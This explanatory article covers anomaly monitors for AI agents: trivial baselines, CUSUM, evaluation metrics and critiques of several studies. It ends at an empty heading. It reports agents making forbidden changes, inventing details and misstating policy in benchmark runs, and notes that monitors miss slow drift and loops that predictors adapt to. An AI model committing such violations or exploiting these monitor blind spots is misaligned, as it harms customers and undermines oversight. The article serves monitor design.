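# Trivial baselines and learned anomaly monitors for AI agents

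## What an agent monitor does and what counts as a trivial baseline

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step. The model requests a tool call, such as a database query or a refund, receives the result, and makes the next request, until it writes a closing message. An anomaly monitor is a separate program that reads the record of these steps and raises an alarm when a step, or a whole attempt at a task, looks unusual. Operators want such monitors because nobody can read every transcript. The usual alternative is to have a second language model judge every step, but *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports that this costs more than the agent itself. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, an AWS guidance page for cloud customers, advises teams to build a profile of each agent's normal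 behaviour and to watch for slow shifts that fixed alert limits miss.

Many monitors use machine learning to build that profile from past runs. But agent records can be so regular that a rule that learns little or nothing sometimes does as well as a learned monitor. Such a rule is called a trivial baseline, and it might predict that the next step will repeat the last one, or that a long run has failed. (The AWS page uses "baseline" differently, to mean the profile of normal behaviour.) A learned monitor's score is hard to interpret without the scores of trivial baselines on the same data.

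### One run as data

Suppose a shop's support agent receives the message "My lamp arrived broken, please refund it." Here is an invented run.

| Step | Action | Result | Symbol | Seconds | Tokens written | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up customer | Record found | FIND | 0.8 | 42 | 0 |
| 2 | Open order | Lamp, delivered | ORDER | 0.9 | 38 | 0 |
| 3 | Ask customer to confirm | "Yes" | TALK | 2.1 | 95 | 0 |
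| 4 | Issue refund | Timeout | REFUND | 5.0 | 51 | 1 |
| 5 | Issue refund | Timeout | REFUND | 5.1 | 51 | 1 |
| 6 | Issue refund | Timeout | REFUND | 5.0 | 51 | 1 |
| 7 | Open order | No refund recorded | ORDER | 0.9 | 38 | 0 |
| 8 | Tell customer a colleague will follow up | Run ends | TALK | 1.9 | 88 | 0 |

The interaction stream is the time-ordered record of messages, tool calls, results and their metadata. A run is one attempt at one task, from first step to last; papers also use the terms trajectory, trace or episode.

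A monitor needs this record in a form it can compute with. The most compact form keeps one symbol per step, as in the fourth column. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) converted twelve public datasets of agent runs this way, mostly by using the tool's name as the symbol, and needed only 6 to 42 distinct symbols per dataset. The refund run becomes FIND, ORDER, TALK, REFUND, REFUND, REFUND, ORDER, TALK. This leaves out the amount of the refund and the wording of the messages.

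The richer form turns each step into a row of numbers. Dubey's basic version has 43 columns. Thirty-two summarise the step's text through a fixed hash of its three-character fragments, and four describe how uncertain the language model was about the tokens it wrote. The remaining seven hold the action type, the logarithm of the latency, the output length and an error flag. More columns do not always help. When Dubey removed the token-uncertainty columns in four datasets, the monitor ranked runs about as well as before. An operator may also have less data, because prompts and internal reasoning are often confidential. For this reason, *TraceAegis* (2025) uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, which a network gateway can log.

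### From rows to an alarm

Failures are rare and labels are expensive, so many monitors use one-class training, in which the developer fits the monitor only on normal or successful runs. The fitted part is often a learned sequence predictor, which predicts the next step, or features of it, from the previous steps. Dubey uses an echo-state network, a recurrent neural network whose internal connections are random and fixed. Dubey fits only the final linear layer, by least squares, which takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a conventionally trained recurrent network.

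Once the next step has occurred, the monitor compares it with the prediction. The size of the error is the surprise. For rows of numbers, Dubey computes

surprise = the largest value, over all columns, of ((predicted − observed) / typical error)²

and averages this over several networks. The typical error comes from healthy runs that played no part in the fitting, so a four-second delay counts for a lot where latency is steady and for little where it always jumps about. For symbols, the surprise is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. A step with probability one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and a step with probability 1/32 carries 5.

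An alarm on any single surprising step would miss slow trouble, because during a gradual drift each step is still easy to predict from the one before. Dubey therefore adds up small excesses with CUSUM, a running sum that E. S. Page published in 1954:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + score_t − k)

Here score_t is the surprise at step *t*, rescaled against healthy runs, and *k* is the amount of surprise treated as ordinary. The sum starts at zero and never falls below it, so a long calm stretch cannot offset later surprise. Suppose the eight steps of the refund run score 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 1.4, 1.2, 1.3, 0.4 and 0.2, with *k* at 0.5. The sum stays at zero for three steps, climbs to 0.9, 1.6 and 2.4 during the retries, then falls to 2.3 and 2.0. With a threshold of 2.2, the alarm goes off at step 6, although the highest single score is only 1.4. Dubey keeps separate sums for text, token uncertainty and action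 data and bases the alarm on the largest, because averaging would dilute a change confined to a few columns.

The threshold also comes from healthy runs. The developer scores a fresh batch of them, records each run's highest score, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those scores exceeds it. That share, called the false-alarm budget, is 5% in much of Dubey's work and 10% in the main results of *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026). False alarms stay within the budget only as long as later healthy runs resemble the batch used to set the threshold.

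### Unusual, failed and harmful

A monitor of this kind measures how far a run departs from past runs, while operators mostly care whether the task failed or the agent did something harmful or forbidden. The literature tends to call all of these anomalies. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, define an anomaly as any occurrence that interrupts a task or keeps the agent from completing it effectively, which makes it a synonym for failure. *TrajAD* (2026) uses "trajectory anomaly" for an erroneous step to which the agent should roll back. *TraceAegis* treats security as sorting runs into normal and abnormal. Dubey tests the same monitors on injected faults, task failures and runs labelled unsafe. Departures from past runs, task failures, and harmful or forbidden actions overlap, but each also occurs without the others.

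Unusual behaviour can be healthy. Dubey calibrated a monitor on runs of one small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, and then applied it to another, Llama 3.1 8B, with matched tasks and tools. The monitor flagged 75% of the healthy Llama runs because the two models produce different streams.

A failed run can also look ordinary and do no damage. In the refund run without the timeouts, for example, the agent opens the order, promises that a colleague will follow up, and stops. Naagarajan and Streif call this an omission. They replayed 596 failed runs from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, to look for a step that had put the goal out of reach. They found such a step in only 66 runs, and in the rest the goal was still attainable when the agent gave up. Among failures with no tool errors, a score for how much a run's text differed from that of successful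 runs did not clearly beat chance.

Harm without failure is also common, at least under a broad definition of harm. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined τ-bench runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 that the benchmark had scored as successes, and found violations in 27–78% of them. A GPT-5 judge labelled the violations, which include invented details and false statements about policy as well as forbidden actions, so the upper figure should not be read as a rate of serious harm. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) counts only breaches of written policy. On AgentDojo, a test suite for tool-using agents, 71 of 570 successful runs contained one. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the counts were 1 of 152 and 10 of 189. The airline benchmark checks the final state of the database, so a run that makes a forbidden change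 to the data often fails the task as well. The overlap between failure and harm therefore depends partly on how a benchmark defines success.

Some harmful actions are common. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies actions that the user requested and that look appropriate, but that break a company rule because the relevant fact is missing from the model's context. Models committed the violation in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases. If nearly every run in a given situation breaks the rule, a monitor fitted to past runs will score the violation as normal. One-class training on "successful" runs has the same weakness. At the rates Cao and colleagues report, at least a quarter of the runs used to define normal behaviour would contain a violation.

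### Scores, and what to compare them with

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 runs, of which 50 failed.

| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 95 | 127 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 855 | 873 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of failures that the monitor flags (32 of 50, or 0.64). The false-alarm rate is the share of good runs that it flags (95 of 950, or 0.10). Precision is the share of flagged runs that are failures (32 of 127, or 0.25). The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of flagged runs that are good (95 of 127, or 0.75). The forecast-verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, calls the first the false alarm rate and the second the false alarm ratio.

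AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If we had only the flags in the table, AUROC would be (0.64 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.77, with ties counting half. When failures become rarer, precision falls but AUROC does not change. With 10 failures per 1,000 runs instead of 50, the same monitor would catch about 6 of them and raise 99 false alarms. These counts are invented but follow a real case. Naagarajan and Streif report that their detector, at a 10% false-alarm rate, has a precision of 0.25 when 5% of runs fail and 0.06 when 1% do.

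Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 0.887 in the table. A program that never flags anything would get 0.95.

Weather forecasters met this problem long ago, since a permanent forecast of "no rain" is nearly always right in a desert. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed scoring probability forecasts by their squared error, summed over the possible outcomes and averaged over the occasions, with 0 as perfect and 2 as the worst possible. In Brier's example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions and the forecaster scored 0.19. That score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of constant forecasts. Someone who couldn't tell one occasion from another could do no better than to say "30%" every time, which would have scored 0.42, and a constant forecast of 20%, taken from the long-run climate, would have scored 0.44.

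Meteorologists now express the comparison as skill. The Bureau of Meteorology's *Australian Water Information Dictionary* gives the formula:

skill = (model's score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

Brier's forecaster has a skill of (0.19 − 0.42) / (0 − 0.42), or about 0.55, against the best constant forecast. A skill of zero means no gain over the reference, and a negative value means that the reference was better. The score therefore depends on the choice of reference. CAWCR notes that random chance is usually not the best reference in meteorology, and prefers the long-term average or persistence, the forecast that conditions will stay as they are. The abstract of *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* describes general agreement that the reference should be the most accurate naive method, and adds that a weighted mix of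 the long-term average and persistence beats either alone. Naagarajan and Streif apply this principle to agents. They use one half of the data to choose the best of several rules that ignore a run's content, score that rule on the other half, and credit a method only with its gain over the rule.

### The baselines, from least to most fitted

The constant guess flags every run, or none, without using any information from the run. Cho and colleagues built a two-rule monitor for SWE-agent, an agent that repairs software, and it reached an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.904. In that dataset 84.3% of runs had failed, and they report that flagging every run gives an F1 of 0.914. A learned monitor can also end up making a nearly constant guess. When Naagarajan and Streif asked a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model whether each run had succeeded, it labeled 99% of the runs as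 failures. Because 596 of the 660 runs had failed, those labels would be right about nine times in ten. If a constant guess scores as well as a monitor, the mix of cases or the choice of metric accounts for the score, and the result doesn't show whether the monitor can detect failures.

A zero-parameter rule uses information from the run but fits nothing to data. For example, it might rank runs by their number of steps, or always blame the last step. For the refund run, these rules return "8" and "step 8". A cutoff such as "more than 12 steps" has one fitted parameter if someone chose the number from past runs. If a zero-parameter rule ties with a learned monitor, run length or step position is enough to match the monitor's score on those labels, without any information about what the agent did. The monitor may still be usable as an alarm, but the test gives no evidence that it responds to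 the agent's behaviour.

Persistence forecasts that the next step will equal the current one. On the symbols of the refund run, two of its seven forecasts are correct, at steps 5 and 6. A learned predictor that forecasts no better than persistence has probably learned to copy the current step in a stream that changes slowly. The two correct forecasts fall in the middle of the retry loop, so persistence has no forecast error where an operator would want an alarm. A learned predictor can therefore match persistence in forecasting error without matching it in detecting failures, and a paper that reports only one of these comparisons does not establish the other.

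Lookup and nearest-neighbour methods fit no model either, but they store past data. Lookup searches for an identical earlier record and returns whatever followed it. A nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar record and scores the new step or run by its distance from that record. The idea predates language-model agents. *Kernel Based Sequential Data Anomaly Detection in Business Process Event Logs* (2015) turned each business case into a sequence of symbols and scored it by the inverse of its similarity to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. If a learned monitor only ties with these methods, remembering past runs is enough to match it. The tie may be a valid result for a repetitive job, or it may mean that the training data contains copies of the test runs.

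Distance from the mean replaces the stored runs with a summary. For each column, the developer computes the mean and standard deviation over normal runs. A step's score is the root-mean-square of its standardised deviations, regardless of where the step falls in the run. Naagarajan and Streif use this score as their main detector. They apply it to the thousands of numbers inside the agent's network just before it acts, and score each run by its highest-scoring step. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.787. Using the highest-scoring step instead of an average over steps may matter a good deal. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) averaged the text representations of all steps in a run and then applied standard outlier detectors, which kept F1 below 0.70 because averaging diluted the unusual steps with ordinary ones. If distance from the mean performs as well as a sequence model, then modelling the order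 of the steps has added nothing on that data.

The simple Markov model predicts each symbol from the previous one, using counts of how often each symbol followed it in past runs. Say REFUND occurred 100 times in healthy runs, followed by another REFUND twice and by TALK 95 times. The model adds one to the count for each of the four possible next symbols so that no probability is zero, which raises the total to 104. A second REFUND then has probability 3/104 and a surprise of 5.1 bits, while TALK has probability 96/104 and a surprise of 0.1 bits. This model catches the retry loop that persistence misses.

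A Markov model with one step of memory is also hard to beat as a forecaster. Over five datasets, Cho and colleagues measured an average surprise of 2.44 bits per step when the forecast used only the overall frequency of each symbol, 0.93 with one step of memory, and 0.73 for the best method they tried, a logistic regression that also used the last several symbols. One step of memory accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the improvement. If a Markov model matches a larger predictor, the larger one has learned no usable pattern beyond which step tends to follow which. Cho and colleagues' proposed automaton makes almost exactly the same next-step forecasts as a table of symbol pairs, so there is no sharp distinction between baseline and learned monitor here.

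## Persistence: forecasting that nothing changes

Persistence, the forecast that the next value will equal the current one, also gives an anomaly score. The score is the error of the forecast, which is simply the size of the last change:

score_t = |x_t − x_{t−1}|

In the refund run, the latencies were 0.8, 0.9, 2.1, 5.0, 5.1, 5.0, 0.9 and 1.9 seconds. From step 2 onwards the scores are 0.1, 1.2, 2.9, 0.1, 0.1, 4.1 and 1.0. They are highest when the agent enters the retry loop at step 4 and when it leaves at step 7, and close to zero in between.

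### How good the forecast is

The forecast's accuracy depends on autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. The lag-1 autocorrelation, *r*, is the correlation between each value and the one just before it. It is close to 1 for minute-by-minute readings of a room's temperature and 0 for a series of coin flips.

Take a stationary series, meaning one whose mean, variance and *r* stay the same throughout, and rescale it to mean 0 and variance 1. Three forecasts have simple mean squared errors:

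- A constant forecast of the mean has an error equal to the variance, which is 1.
- Persistence has the error 1 + 1 − 2*r* = 2(1 − *r*). This comes from multiplying out (x_{t+1} − x_t)², since each square averages 1 and the product of neighbours averages *r*.
- A fitted linear forecast, *a* times the current value, has the error 1 − 2*ar* + *a*². The best choice is *a* = *r*, which gives 1 − *r*².

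| *r* | Constant | Persistence | Best linear | Best linear's gain over persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.0975 | 2.5% |

Persistence has a lower error than the constant when *r* is above 0.5. A learned model can reduce persistence's error by at most a fraction (1 − *r*)/2, which shrinks as the series becomes smoother. This limit is only 2.5% at *r* = 0.95, but at *r* = 0 even the constant halves persistence's error. A percentage gain over persistence therefore means little without *r* or the constant's error.

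These limits assume a first-order series, in which the past affects the next value only through the current one. They apply to every possible model if the noise also follows a bell curve. In real streams, earlier values or other columns may also help predict the next value, and a learned model can then gain more.

The best linear forecast is a weighted mix of the mean and persistence, which meteorologists proposed as a reference. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* reported that, by 1992, meteorologists had known for over thirty years when each naive forecast does better, but this had little effect on practice. The paper also warned that adopting the mix would lower many published skill scores.

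### A 41.7% gain over the wrong baseline

Hunt's *Cognitive Dynamics of an Epistemically Constrained Language Model Agent* applies a learned sequence predictor to the logged state of one agent, a conversational program named Clint. Hunt built Clint and recorded its monitoring variables from October 2025 to February 2026. Software around the language model computes these variables, which have names such as quality decay, paradox and entropy debt. The log holds 2,992 conversational turns in 545 sessions, with 21 columns that vary. Hunt used a small neural network to predict all 21 values for each turn from those of the turn before, and tested it on 100 sessions, each time training on all the others.

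Hunt's abstract reports an error 41.7% below that of persistence. It describes the signal as strongest in quality decay, emotional processing and paradox detection, where the gains are 46 to 53%. Since these columns have almost no autocorrelation, Hunt concludes that the network found "genuine transition dynamics rather than simple momentum". But a gain of about 50% is what a constant would achieve on such columns. Hunt's results tables do include a constant-mean baseline:

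| Column | *r* | Constant | Persistence | Network | Gain over persistence | Gain over constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality decay | −0.005 | 1.089 | 2.336 | 1.104 | 52.8% | −1.3% |
| Emotional | 0.026 | 0.773 | 1.556 | 0.797 | 48.8% | −3.2% |
| Paradox | 0.093 | 0.963 | 1.842 | 0.989 | 46.3% | −2.7% |
| Shannon entropy | 0.537 | 1.017 | 0.852 | 0.659 | 22.7% | 35.2% |
| Entropy debt | 0.955 | 0.557 | 0.082 | 0.100 | −21.9% | 82.0% |
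| Tension type | 0.962 | 0.894 | 0.058 | 0.064 | −9.8% | 92.9% |
| Average of all 21 | | 0.963 | 1.454 | 0.848 | 41.7% | 12.0% |

The constant beat the network on all three highlighted columns, so these results give no evidence that the network learned dynamics there. The network also did worse than persistence on the two smoothest columns, where the formula allows an improvement of about 2% over persistence. It did beat both baselines on Shannon entropy and several other columns.

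Over all 21 columns, the network's gain over the constant forecast is 12%. If we use the better naive forecast for each column, the average naive error is 0.892 and the gain falls to 5%. We can estimate the error of a model with one fitted coefficient per column by multiplying each column's constant error by 1 − *r*². The average is about 0.845, slightly below the network's 0.848. Hunt did not fit such a model, so this is only an estimate, and on Shannon entropy the network's error is lower than the estimated one (0.659 against 0.724). Still, the estimate suggests that the network learned little overall beyond each column's own autocorrelation.

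Hunt also gave the network three features of the user's message and the reply: message length, question density and the ratio of reply to message length. Hunt saw no improvement and inferred that internal dynamics drive the agent's state more than the user does. But Hunt lists all three features among the 21 inputs the network already had, so adding them again could not have tested the inference.

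Hunt proposes to use such a predictor to catch new kinds of failure, but the study includes no test of anomaly detection.

### When good forecasts make poor alarms

A better forecaster can be a worse detector. The clearest example is a looping agent, whose next step is easy to predict even though its behaviour is wrong. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) define a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one with the same arguments and gets the same result. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on CodeGym, a set of tasks that need many tool calls. It looped in 29.0% of runs when it could read its full history, and in 57.3% when it had to summarise older steps to save space. Across six models working from such summaries, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted a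 stricter pattern, the same call with the same arguments at least three turns in a row, and found it in 12.4% of one model's runs and 28.9% of another's.

A simple rule can catch loops by inverting the persistence score and raising an alarm when nothing changes. Chen and colleagues note that OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a rule of this kind, which detects a loop after four consecutive steps with identical actions and identical results. That rule would miss the three refund attempts in our example, but lowering the limit to three would catch them at step 6.

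Agents that repeat themselves often fail, but some still succeed. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counted steps that an agent had already executed at least twice in the same situation. These occurred in 44 of 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, and 30 of those 44 tasks failed. They also occurred in 64 of 100 MapReader tasks, of which 61 failed, and in 51 of 100 cooking tasks, of which 44 failed. The paper therefore treats repetition as a signal to bring in help, not as proof of failure.

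A loop stops surprising a learned predictor if the predictor adapts to it. The Markov model of the refund agent has fixed probabilities, so it gives every repeated refund the same 5.1 bits of surprise. A predictor that takes recent steps as context can pick up the loop as a new pattern and forecast it correctly. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Uray, Messineo and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in sensor data from a water-treatment plant. The study used TimesFM, a large pre-trained forecasting model from Google, to predict each of 51 sensor channels from its last 100 values. The error jumped at the start and end of an anomaly but fell to nearly zero in between, because the model's whole window then lay inside the anomaly.

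Uray and colleagues report an F1 close to zero for this detector. That is puzzling because they chose the threshold that maximised F1 on the test data, and a threshold low enough to flag everything should have scored well above zero. But the shape of the error curve supports their explanation. They also fed TimesFM's internal representations to a standard outlier detector, which reached an F1 of 0.480. On the same benchmark, the magnitude of the sensor readings and the distance to the nearest normal reading both score 0.782. These baselines compare each reading with a fixed reference for normal operation, so a long anomaly continues to look abnormal until it ends. The study covers one forecasting model and one plant, and Uray and colleagues cite better results that others obtained with a different pre-trained model.

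A legitimate change of task phase causes the opposite error, a large surprise in a healthy run. In the refund run, latency rises by 1.2 seconds at step 3, when the agent stops looking up records and talks to the customer. This rise scores twelve times as high as either repeated refund attempt. The highest score comes at step 7, where the agent abandons the retries and checks the order, perhaps its most sensible move in the run. TimesFM also produced spikes of error at sharp but normal transitions in the plant's signals.

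Other evidence, however, suggests that the choice of forecaster matters. *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) combined four forecasters with four ways of turning their errors into alarms, on 58 series from the Numenta benchmark of operational and sensor data. F1 ranged from 0.344 to 0.688 across forecasters, but only from 0.621 to 0.688 across alarm methods. A poor forecaster makes large errors on normal data, which hide the anomalies, so better forecasts should help unless the anomaly itself is easy to forecast. Numenta's labels are also disputed, as discussed below in the history of one-line detectors.

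### Slow drift

Suppose an agent's latency rises by 0.02 seconds per step while ordinary jitter is about 0.3 seconds. After 200 steps the agent is 4 seconds slower, but no single change has stood out from the jitter. Dubey added CUSUM to the surprise score for this kind of gradual drift.

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, measured how fast a drift in sensor readings must be before prediction errors reveal it. The experiments used four simulated robots whose controllers were trained by reinforcement learning and involved no language model. For each robot, Hong trained a neural network to predict the next sensor reading from the current reading and action. In each 1,000-step test episode, Hong added a steadily growing offset to the velocity readings after step 300, at one of 16 rates. Three kinds of detector monitored the prediction error. One compared the smoothed error with its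 level before the drift, one tracked the error's variance, and one flagged errors above a high percentile of earlier errors. Each condition had 80 episodes.

For every robot, the detector went from almost never catching the drift to almost always catching it within a narrow range of drift rates. Below that range, the drift stayed within the normal variation of the errors. The position of the range depended on the detector's settings and the robot.

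For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, a larger network cut the normal prediction error from 0.254 to 0.145 but barely changed the detection curves. Hong attributes this to the detector dividing each error by the usual spread of errors, so that signal and noise shrink together. Accuracy was also a poor predictor of detection across robots. The network for Hopper, a one-legged robot, had the lowest error of the four, yet drift had to be faster on Hopper than on the other robots for the smoothed-error detector to detect it.

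Hopper also often fell before any alarm. At a drift rate of 0.05, it fell after 25 steps on average and no detector raised an alarm, because the detectors needed roughly 50 steps of drifting data. Hopper is unstable anyway, and fell in about half of the episodes with almost no drift. Such a detector would have even less time with a language-model agent that finishes its task in 20 steps.

Hong claims that no detector ever noticed a drift that follows a sine wave, and argues that this is because positive and negative deviations cancel over each cycle. This explanation does not fit the method well, because squared errors do not cancel and one detector compares individual errors with the baseline. A simpler explanation is that the wave changes slowly. It takes 100 steps to complete a cycle, so even at the highest intensity, 0.5, the offset changes by at most about 0.03 from one step to the next.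 A network that predicts the next reading from an already corrupted one will probably carry most of the offset into its forecast, much as persistence would. The comparison with steady drift is also uneven. At an intensity of 0.01, the steady drift reaches an offset of 7 by the end of the episode, while the wave never exceeds 0.01. The experiment therefore shows that these detectors miss small, slow oscillations, which is a weaker result than Hong's conclusion that periodic drift is undetectable in principle.

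Hong rejects CUSUM because the normal prediction errors were not stationary and it raised false alarms in more than 95% of cases without drift. Dubey sets the CUSUM threshold from complete runs of healthy agents, so the calibration already includes ordinary fluctuations within a run. Neither result shows how CUSUM would perform on an agent whose normal behaviour changes from month to month.

### One-line detectors, by hand and by language model

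Researchers on sensor data met the problem of trivial baselines before agent monitors existed. By 2020, many papers were reporting success with deep networks on a handful of public benchmarks. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, checked how many of the benchmark series a single line of MATLAB code could solve, using only basic operations such as means, maxima and differences between neighbouring values. A typical line raises an alarm when

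|x_t − x_{t−1}| > *m* + *c*·*s* + *b*

where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the changes in a window of *k* points, and *c* and *b* are constants. This is the persistence score with a moving threshold. Lines of this kind, some of them using signed changes, solved 316 of the 367 series in Yahoo's benchmark, or 86.1%. Wu and Keogh consider that competitive with most papers that had used the data. For more than half of the series, the constant *b* was the only number they needed. Some spacecraft series from NASA contain signals that suddenly freeze, and for those they suggested an alarm after three equal values in a row, which is close to the rule for looping agents.

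Wu and Keogh searched for *k*, *c* and *b* separately for each series until the line matched the labels, which an operator facing new data can't do because there are no labels to match. Their result shows that success on these series is no evidence for a complicated detector. It doesn't show that a one-line rule would work in practice, and they don't claim that it would. They also found errors in the labels. In Numenta's record of New York taxi demand, the benchmark marks five anomalies, but they found at least seven other events that equally deserved the label, including Independence Day. A detector would have lost points for flagging those events. Wu and Keogh urged researchers to abandon the Yahoo, Numenta and NASA benchmarks, along with a set of server data, and published a replacement, the UCR archive.

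*Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (Berghaus, 2026) returned to the idea of a very short detector, but used a language model to write it. Claude Opus 4.8 edited a short Python program about 100 times in an hour, and Berghaus kept the version that scored best. Each version was scored on artificial anomalies, such as frozen sensors and stretched cycles, that Berghaus had inserted into the training part of each series. The search therefore avoided the weakness of Wu and Keogh's rules, which they had tuned on the correct labels.

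The best program for single series describes each window by 19 numbers and does not use the last change. Most of the numbers record how the signal's energy divides between fast and slow rhythms, and one reacts when part of the window freezes. The program then computes the Mahalanobis distance from normal windows, a distance from the mean that accounts for correlations between the numbers. On the single-series part of TSB-AD, a large collection of benchmarks, it scored 53.9 on VUS-PR, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall over all thresholds. The closest published methods scored 35.0 or less. The same distance scored only 28.4 with a standard set of features, so the choice of features accounts for much of the success. The program also took more first places than any deep or pre-trained detector in the comparison. TSB-AD still contains Yahoo, Numenta and NASA series, but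 the program led on the UCR archive as well. On another collection, TAB, the decades-old clustering method KMeans beat the program on VUS-PR for single series, by 0.362 to 0.319 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In Berghaus's experiments, a search driven by GPT 5.6 Terra also produced a detector based on changes. The detector converts each value to its percentile in the training data and adds up the absolute changes within a window. It transferred badly, with a VUS-PR of 0.236 on single series in TAB. On the Yahoo series, where Wu and Keogh's difference rules had done well, it scored 9.2 against 75.2 for the Opus program. The percentile step may be the cause, since it maps spikes of any height to the top of the scale.

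*LLM-Assisted Logic Rule Learning* (2026) uses a language model to label plotted series with the help of business context, then to draft explicit detection rules from those labels and refine them. People can read and correct the rules, although mistakes in the model's labels may carry over into the rules.

All of these detectors worked on sensor or operational data. The Opus program and the baselines that beat TimesFM on the water-plant data compare the present with a fixed model of normal behaviour, so they might catch loops and drift that a detector could not catch by measuring only the size of the last change.

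### A thousand steps are not a thousand observations

Autocorrelation also affects how much evidence a test contains. If each step resembles the one before, a new step adds little information. Stan's *effective sample size* page, part of the documentation of a statistical programming language, defines the effective sample size as the number of independent samples that would allow an equally precise estimate. For the mean of a first-order series of *n* values, it is approximately

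n_eff = *n*(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

The formula comes from the variance of the average, which is 1/*n* for *n* independent values of variance 1. With autocorrelation, each value has a correlation of *r* with its neighbours, *r*² with the values two steps away, and so on. Adding these terms multiplies the variance by 1 + 2(*r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …), which equals (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*).

At *r* = 0.9, 1,000 steps carry about as much information on the mean as 53 independent ones. *Accounting for Autocorrelation*, a set of teaching notes, advises using the smaller number wherever *n* appears in a standard error. Here that more than quadruples the standard error, from 0.032 to 0.138 for a series of variance 1. Zięba (2010) explains in *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data* that the usual formula for the variance also fails under autocorrelation. The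 documentation of NCL, a programming language for climate data, restricts the simple formula to series of at least 50 values, which excludes many single agent runs. In Hunt's data, the 2,992 turns amount to about 70 independent values of entropy debt. Logging the same row twice in succession raises *n* and *r* without adding information.

For agents, even the corrected number can be too high. The formula assumes that the correlation between steps fades as they get further apart, but all steps of a run share a task, a user and a model version, so step 1 and step 40 may remain related. When each run has a single label, such as success or failure, 20 runs provide 20 labels, however many steps they contain.

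Developers should therefore split their data by run. If they assign steps to training and test sets at random, step 17 of a run may land in the test set while steps 16 and 18 are in the training set. A model can then score well by interpolating between near-copies, which it could not do on a new run. Hunt avoided this by holding out whole sessions. Developers should also compute error bars by run. A common method, the bootstrap, draws many new samples from the data with replacement and records how much the result varies. On agent data, it should draw whole runs. If it draws single steps, the interval for 20 runs of 50 steps will be about as narrow as if the developer had observed 1,000 separate runs.

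## Nearest neighbours, lookup and duplicated rows

Persistence compares each step only with the one before it, while the nearest-neighbour score compares a step or a run with a whole stored reference set:

score(*x*) = the smallest *d*(*x*, *r*) over all records *r* in the reference set

The reference set usually holds normal training data. Developers have to choose the distance *d*. For rows of numbers, it is often the straight-line distance after rescaling the columns so that none dominates because its numbers are large. For sequences of symbols, it can be the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. Suppose the stored run closest to the failed refund run is FIND, ORDER, TALK, REFUND, TALK. The failed run has two more REFUNDs and one more ORDER, so its score is 3. Many versions average the distances to the *k* nearest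 records, which makes the score less sensitive to a single odd record.

Exact lookup is the limiting case, in which the distance is 0 for an identical record and 1 for any other, so it flags any record that was not in the training data. The result depends on what the developer looks up. Looking up single symbols finds nothing new in the refund run, because healthy runs also contain REFUND and ORDER, but looking up whole runs flags it as new. With pairs of neighbouring symbols, lookup does not flag REFUND, REFUND, because that pair occurs in the healthy runs of the Markov example. The Markov model still gives the pair a high surprise because it is rare.

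### How copies get into agent records

Lookup works well when normal records repeat, and agents produce repeated records in several ways.

| Source | Example | Where the copies usually fall |
|---|---|---|
| Retries | The agent sends a refund request again after a timeout | Next to each other |
| Polling | The agent asks every ten seconds whether a report is ready | Next to each other |
| Double logging | The agent's framework and a network gateway both record one call | Next to each other |
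| Templated tasks | The agent checks the delivery status of thousands of orders | In different runs |
| Repeated attempts | A benchmark runs each task several times | In different runs |

Whether two records count as copies depends on which columns we keep. If we keep only the symbol, seconds, tokens and error flag for each step of the refund run, steps 4 and 6 are identical and step 5 differs from them by a tenth of a second. Rounding to whole seconds makes all three the same. Steps 2 and 7 are also identical, although the result of step 2 showed a delivered lamp and the result of step 7 showed that no refund had gone through. They would differ if we included the text of the results.

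Adjacent duplicate rows raise a stream's autocorrelation, which makes the persistence baseline look strong. Developers can collapse them into one row, but they need to keep a count, because the repetition may be the fault that the monitor should catch. Copies that fall on both sides of the train/test split inflate the scores of lookup and of any learned model large enough to memorise its training data. Splitting by run does not remove these copies, because two runs of the same task can be identical.

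### What copies do to a score

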